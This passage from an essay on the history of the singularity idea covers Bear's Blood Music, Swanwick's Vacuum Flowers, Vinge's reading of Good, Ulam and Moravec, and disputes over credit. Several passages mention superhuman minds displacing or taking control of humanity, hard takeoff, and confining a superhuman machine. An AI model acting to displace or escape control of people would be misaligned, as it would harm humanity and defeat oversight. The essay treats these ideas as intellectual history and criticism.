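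Edward Milligan, a doctor and old friend of Ulam, realises what will happen if the cells get out. He kills Ulam, but he is already infected. Milligan narrates the short story, even as the cells rebuild him and his wife, so Bear can describe the event from the inside for as long as Milligan can still speak as one person. Milligan's last thoughts include an answer to Fermi's paradox. Perhaps nobody has visited the Earth from the stars because other civilizations also turned inwards and found enough to explore at the scale of a grain of sand.

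In the novel, the cells go on to transform almost everyone in North America, and Bear needed new witnesses for this. One is Suzy McKenzie, a young woman in New York whom the cells leave unchanged while her family and neighbours dissolve. She understands very little of what she sees. Another is the scientist Michael Bernard, who carries the cells to an isolation laboratory in Germany and talks with them. He understands more than Suzy, but only what the cells can explain to him, and he eventually joins them. In the end, the cells pack so much thinking into so little space that physical laws begin to change. Hawley (2019), in *Blood Music*, describes the outcome as a universe in which "thought can reshape reality".

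Kirkus Reviews called the story splendid but the novel "woefully ragged and aimless". The difference may partly reflect the difficulty of the subject. The story can end when Milligan is no longer himself, as "True Names" ends at an old woman's door, but the novel has to continue for another couple of hundred pages.

In 1993 Vinge credited Bear with showing major changes "in a matter of hours", and in his 2005 talk he used "Blood Music" as his example of a hard takeoff, a transition that might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. He thought it would resemble an avalanche or an earthquake more than a social change, and that it might start as a side effect of "some random, innocent experiment". He said hard takeoffs made for fun stories, but few that anyone would want to be in. He was much more hopeful about a soft takeoff, which would last for years.

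Bear's cells can spread this fast because they reproduce themselves and use people's bodies as raw material, whereas a machine that designs a better machine must wait for a factory to build it. If every carrier infected nine more people a day, the total would grow tenfold daily and, from one carrier, pass 400 million, roughly the population of North America at the time, in under nine days. The cells' intelligence hardly affects this calculation, since an ordinary disease that spread as easily would take the same time, but it does affect what they do once they infect people.

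### Death or growth?

In *Blood Music*, the cells record the people they absorb and can recreate them, so they would not consider this a massacre. Bernard carries on as a mind among the cells, and so do people who had seemed dead. Some readers still see the absorption as a massacre. SFWA's *Blood Music* describes the subject as "the imminent destruction of mankind", and Gollancz's *Blood Music* (2015) describes "a slimy biological singularity" that is unfortunate for humanity.

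Whether this is survival depends on whether a copy of a person is still that person, a question Debby Charteris also raised by moving into a computer in "True Names". But Charteris chose to move, whereas nobody asked the population of North America, and that would be unacceptable even if the copies were perfect.

Vinge returned to the question in the Lightspeed interview with an example that involves no copying. He compared himself with the fertilised egg he had grown from. He was sure he understood the egg as well as it had ever understood itself, but it could not have understood him, and very little of it was left. Most people would call that growth, since the egg had no plans or friendships to lose. The comparison is less reassuring than it first seems, because an adult who turned into something equally remote would lose both.

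In *Marooned in Realtime*, the settlers who believe in a singularity think that the people who disappeared went somewhere better and that they themselves are stranded. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction compares the Earth they find to "an abandoned playground", which suggests children who have grown up. But it also criticizes Vinge's coldness, and Marta's death, which he describes more fully than any other, is nothing like growing up, as she leaves behind a body and a diary.

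### Neighbours of a single mind

Swanwick's *Vacuum Flowers* ran as a serial in *Isaac Asimov's Science Fiction Magazine* in 1986 and 1987 and came out as a book in February 1987. By the time it opens, everybody on Earth belongs to one mind, the Comprise. According to Kirkus Reviews, a planet-wide computer network joined them together, and the result is "vastly intelligent but error-prone". Because the merger has already happened, the reader never sees how it felt or needs to know exactly how long it took.

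The story follows the people who escaped, who live in asteroids, comets and artificial habitats throughout the solar system. They can talk to the Comprise and trade with it, but they fear its power. Distance helps explain how a merger could stop at one planet. A radio signal can reach the opposite side of the Earth in less than a tenth of a second, but it needs at least three minutes to reach Mars. Brains that far apart could exchange messages, but the delay would make it very hard for them to think as one mind.

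The colonists see joining the Comprise as death because it would end them as individuals. Swanwick complicates this view by making their own minds nearly as artificial, since they buy new skills and personalities as programs for the brain. The heroine was once Eucrasia Walsh, who tested such personalities for a living. According to Publishers Weekly's *Vacuum Flowers*, one of them was accidentally burned into her brain and erased her own. The new person, Rebel Elizabeth Mudlark, defends her individuality against the Comprise, though she exists only because Eucrasia lost hers. She is also on the run from the corporation that owns the design of her personality, and EBSCO's *Vacuum Flowers by Michael Swanwick* emphasises that she wants to stay who she is. Her ally Wyeth has several personalities that he made himself.

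According to Speculiction (2018), the novel examines what autonomy means under such conditions but is more a tour of Swanwick's imagination than a focused story. The novel does show that a writer can portray a superhuman mind directly if that mind makes mistakes and wants something from ordinary people. But these traits make the Comprise seem more like a formidable foreign power than the impenetrable future of Vinge's column.

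### What the plots can show

Each author used a different part of the idea. *The Peace War* is about what might prevent a singularity and makes none of the four claims directly. *Marooned in Realtime* depends on acceleration, on people raising their own intelligence to progress faster, and on the resulting unpredictability. It has almost no displacement, because if Lu and Blumenthal are right, nothing took humanity's place. In *Blood Music*, cells that learn to improve themselves displace humanity. In *Vacuum Flowers*, one mind has displaced billions of separate minds on one planet, but there is no continuing runaway.

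These novels are not evidence that the claims are true. Bear invented his bacteria that become as clever as mice, so they teach biologists nothing about what DNA can compute. Vinge could extend his curves of progress to 2210 simply by choosing that date. The novels also contradict each other about what the change leaves behind, which is an empty planet in one, a transformed continent in another and a hostile neighbour in a third.

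Stories can even make readers worse at judging the odds. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with professional forecasters. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations that year. They asked another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be broken off. The second group gave the higher figure, which can't be right, because every case in which both events happen is also a case in which relations are broken off. The added detail made the event easier to imagine, so it seemed more probable, and a novel adds hundreds of pages of such detail.

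A plot can still help show what a claim requires. Vinge's empty Earth makes it obvious that a peaceful departure would need everyone to leave, which is easy to miss in a general statement about humanity moving on. Bear's story shows that for a transition to happen within days, the new minds must be able to spread without waiting for factories. Whether anything in the real world meets that condition is a separate question. In the 2005 talk, Vinge cited non-fiction books by Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, as well as a novel, in support of a soft takeoff. For a hard takeoff, he listed only "Blood Music".

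## Which of these sources Vinge knew, and when

If the reprint of "Bookworm, Run!" follows the magazine's text, Vinge published all four claims in the story's last pages in March 1966. He added the word "singularity" in the *Omni* column of January 1983. Stent's book (1969) and Moravec's essay (1979) therefore came too late to give him the idea, though either could have affected how he presented it in the column. More likely sources are Ulam's tribute (1958), Good's lecture and paper (1959 and 1965) and Anderson's story (1962).

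Nearly all the evidence about which of these works Vinge knew, and when, comes from his own remarks between 1993 and 2012, and his memory for dates was not exact. In 2003, for example, he dated Good's 1965 paper to the early 1960s.

### What Vinge said about his reading

In the 2001 interview excerpted in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*, Vinge said that for the NASA paper he "tried to look at precursors". This is good evidence that he searched for earlier versions of the idea about ten years after he named it, but not that everything he listed was new to him, because anyone looking for precursors starts with the ones he remembers. He also said that others had been talking about such ideas before 1982, but he didn't say who they were or whether he knew of them at the time.

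Two years later, Vinge told Blaschke, "I've discovered that a statistician named I.J. Good had a paper" that did "a very clear-cut job with these ideas". He had just described his 1982 panel and his 1966 story, so it sounds as if he came across Good afterwards. He didn't say when. He had probably seen the paper itself by March 1993, because he quoted two separate passages from it in the NASA essay.

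In the bibliography of that essay, however, Vinge asks for help finding where Good had published his "Meta-Golden Rule" about how superior beings should treat their inferiors. He had a "clear recollection of hearing about it sometime in the 1960s". If he was right, he had connected Good's name with superior beings more than ten years before the *Omni* column.

Both statements can be true. Vinge had Good's paper in 1993 and still couldn't find the rule in it, so he probably remembered it from somewhere else. He wrote of "hearing about" it, which could mean a conversation or a magazine column. People on the Internet pointed him to related items about "metalaw", a proposed code of conduct for dealing with extraterrestrials. The rule doesn't mention machines, so somebody could have learned it there without hearing that a machine might design a better machine. Vinge may also have heard the rule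 in the 1960s and attached Good's name to it later.

The 1993 note therefore shows at most that Vinge knew one of Good's sayings in the 1960s. He read Good's paper sometime between 1965 and 1993, but it's unclear from the evidence whether he read it before or after his *Omni* article.

Vinge seems never to have said when he read Ulam's tribute to von Neumann. He could easily have seen it early, since he was a mathematician and it appeared in the *Bulletin* of the American Mathematical Society. But in both 1993 and 2001 he remarked that von Neumann "even uses the term", which suggests that he came across it there after using it himself. In *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012), an interview for *Wired*, he recalled that the word probably came to him while he was speaking on the 1982 panel, and that he was thinking of black holes, which let out only a few kinds of information. A mathematician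 who had taken the word from Ulam would more naturally have explained it with complex analysis. Vinge could still have read the tribute years earlier and forgotten it.

In the same interview, Vinge said the other panelists were Marvin Minsky and the science-fiction writers Robert Sheckley and Jim Hogan. He thought the idea of superhuman machines went back at least to the 1950s, and that the idea of a future nobody could understand "was probably lurking out there too". He believed his only special contribution on the panel was the term. The "probably" suggests he was guessing that somebody had said it before, rather than remembering a source.

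Vinge's clearest contact with another precursor before *Omni* was a conversation with Hans Moravec. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) includes a 2008 interview in which Vinge said that he first met Moravec at the 1982 conference and that Moravec "already knew all this". Moravec objected only to the word "singularity". Moravec must be the unnamed friend in robotics who planned to keep up with rising intelligence and so expected to find the future intelligible. By this account, Vinge had already worked out his position, and Moravec contributed an objection to it. Vinge didn't accept the objection, since he called the future "impenetrable" in *Omni* a few months later.

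### The thirty sources of 1993

The bibliography in NASA's proceedings has the same thirty entries as Vinge's own copy. Thirteen, counting the Meta-Golden Rule, refer to material from before the *Omni* column, one is the column itself, and two are private communications. The other fourteen appeared later, so they could not have influenced him by January 1983.

Vinge cited most of the entries for side issues, such as how to connect nerves to silicon chips or whether life could last as long as the universe. He cited only six, two of them his own, as anticipating the singularity.

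The editions Vinge cited are poor evidence of when he read these works. He cited Frank Herbert's *Dune* in a 1985 edition but added that *Analog* had serialised it in the 1960s, when he was selling stories to that magazine, so he may well have read it twenty years before that edition. He cited Alfvén's book in a 1969 paperback called *The End of Man?*, which he could just as easily have bought old in 1992 as new. He gave page numbers for Anderson's "Kings Who Die" in a magazine from March 1962, but that date is certainly misleading, because he didn't know the story when he planned his own in 1962.

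Vinge could have known a source without listing it. The NASA paper discusses Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, yet none of its thirty bibliography entries is by Asimov. A longer version of the list, which a blog reproduced as Vinge's *Bibliography of the Singularity* (2010), adds Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942). Campbell, von Foerster and Lukasiewicz are missing from both versions, though Vinge had sold stories to Campbell and had quoted a rejection letter from him in print in 1987. Moravec and Minsky are listed only for books from the 1980s.

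The earliest notable omission is the English writer Samuel Butler, who published "Darwin Among the Machines" in 1863. In a passage lukeprog quotes, Butler warned that people were "creating our own successors" by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and that humans would eventually become "the inferior race". He called for the immediate destruction of every machine.

In a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Alan Turing said that once machines began to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He referred there to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). Vinge's early work lacks this kind of direct evidence of influence.

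Vinge taught computer science, so he had certainly heard of Turing, but he may not have known this talk. He had at least encountered Butler's idea secondhand. The NASA paper mentions the law against thinking machines in *Dune*, which follows a revolt that Herbert called the Butlerian Jihad, probably after Butler.

The third notable omission is Lem. *Golem XIV* appeared in English several years before Vinge compiled his list, so he either missed it or chose to leave it out.

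### The evidence for each source

| Source | Date | Claims | Did Vinge know it by January 1983? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, "Darwin Among the Machines" | 1863 | Displacement | Unknown | Not on his list, though *Dune* is |
| Campbell, "The Last Evolution" | 1932 | Self-improvement, displacement | Unknown | He sold stories to Campbell, but this one is not on his list |
| Turing's talk | 1951 | Displacement, with a hint of self-improvement | Unknown | Not on his list |
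| Von Neumann's remark in Ulam's tribute | 1958 | Acceleration, and a vague form of unpredictability | Probably not | He traced the word to black holes and looked for precursors later |
| Good's lecture and paper | 1959 and 1965 | Self-improvement, with displacement as a possibility and a hint of unpredictability | Unclear | He remembered one of Good's sayings from the 1960s but "discovered" the paper at an unknown date |
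| Von Foerster's doomsday equation | 1960 | Acceleration | Unknown | Not on his list |
| Anderson, "Kings Who Die" | 1962 | None directly; it is about amplification | Unclear | On his list, but he didn't know it when he planned "Bookworm, Run!" |
| Campbell's rejection letter | 1962 to 1971 | Unpredictability, as a problem for authors | Yes | He received it and later quoted it |
| Lem's *Summa Technologiae* and *Golem XIV* | 1964 to 1981 | Acceleration up to a limit, then self-improvement and unpredictability | Very unlikely | No English translation existed |
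| Alfvén, *The Tale of the Big Computer* | 1966 | Displacement | Unknown | On his list in a 1969 edition |
| Stent, *The Coming of the Golden Age* | 1969 | Acceleration, but soon to end | Unknown | On his list, with a page reference in the text |
| Darrach's article in *Life* | 1970 | Self-improvement, unpredictability, displacement | Unknown | Not on his list, though he shared a panel with Minsky in 1982 |
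| Lukasiewicz, "The Ignorance Explosion" | 1974 | Unpredictability, with displacement as a possibility | Unknown | Not on his list |
| Moravec's essay in *Analog* | 1979 | Self-improvement, displacement | The views, yes; the essay, unknown | He talked with Moravec in August 1982 |

The rejection letter is the only written source that Vinge definitely knew. By his account, it made him take the problem of unpredictability seriously. He already had the idea, because General Pederson had expressed it in the story Campbell printed.

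Independent discovery is the likelier explanation for most of the other similarities. Vinge told Blaschke that people who think about technical progress come to the problem "for the most part independently", and 1966 is a good example. The timeline by lukeprog lists two works from that year about nations competing to build superhuman machines. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, the United States and the Soviet Union race to build such computers. The other work, by a writer named Cade, argued that nations would have to hand control to machines or submit to a nation that had already done so. Pederson reasons similarly when he decides to develop the brain link before the Soviets do. The three writers are much more likely to have all been thinking about the nuclear arms race than to have copied one another within a few months.

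### The dispute over credit

Many histories start with von Neumann or Good. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits Good in its title, and the survey *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says he "first formulated" the idea. The best argument for this view is that credit normally goes to whoever publishes first, whether or not later authors have read them. Good described smarter machines, the runaway and the possible extermination of humanity 24 years before the *Omni* column. Ulam had printed the word "singularity" a year before Good's description. Vinge praised Good's paper and claimed only the term as his contribution to the 1982 panel.

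The Australian writer Damien Broderick, whose book *The Spike* (1997) is about the singularity, argues that starting with von Neumann and Good gives Vinge too little credit. The best argument for Vinge is that neither man had described what people now mean by "singularity". Ulam's sentence doesn't mention smarter minds, and Vinge told Orban that without them, von Neumann's vision of progress too fast to understand "probably isn't going to happen". Good described smarter minds but only hinted that they would make the future unpredictable. Vinge combined these ideas, and his was the version that spread most. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* accepts that earlier versions exist but calls Vinge's 1993 paper the "locus classicus", the standard source.

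Vinge also added to the case against himself by quoting Ulam and Good one after the other in 1993, an order that many later histories follow. He may even have supplied some of the words attributed to von Neumann. Singularity Weblog credits von Neumann with a "working definition" of the singularity as the moment after which technological progress becomes "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated". Ulam's sentence contains nothing like this, but Vinge's 2005 slides summarised Ulam's tribute as the notion that progress "may become incomprehensibly complex and rapid". The definition could be a garbled version of that summary.

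Other writers give Vinge too much credit. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) traces the "true origin" of the extinction warning to the *Omni* column and says the mechanism proposed there was recursive self-improvement. The passage it quotes mentions neither extinction nor self-improvement, and Good had written about both in 1959. *The Singularity Warfare* (2025) dates the NASA paper to 1983, which credits Vinge with the full argument ten years too early.

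*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent debates about the future of AI are philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, more than disagreements about the technologies themselves. The dispute over credit for the singularity idea seems similar, which would help explain why it lasts. People have good reason to start with von Neumann if they think the singularity is mainly about accelerating technology, and with Good if they think it is about machines that improve themselves.

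lukeprog sensibly argues that the ideas "grew and mutated" as they passed between many people over decades, rather than coming from a few great men, but his timeline gives Vinge too little credit. Vinge gets an entry of his own only for the 1993 argument about confining a superhuman machine, while the claim of unpredictability is credited to Lukasiewicz in 1974. General Pederson, a character in Vinge's first story about a superhuman mind, had made that claim eight years earlier. Vinge's case for priority on it rests on that story, which came out long before he had a name for the idea.
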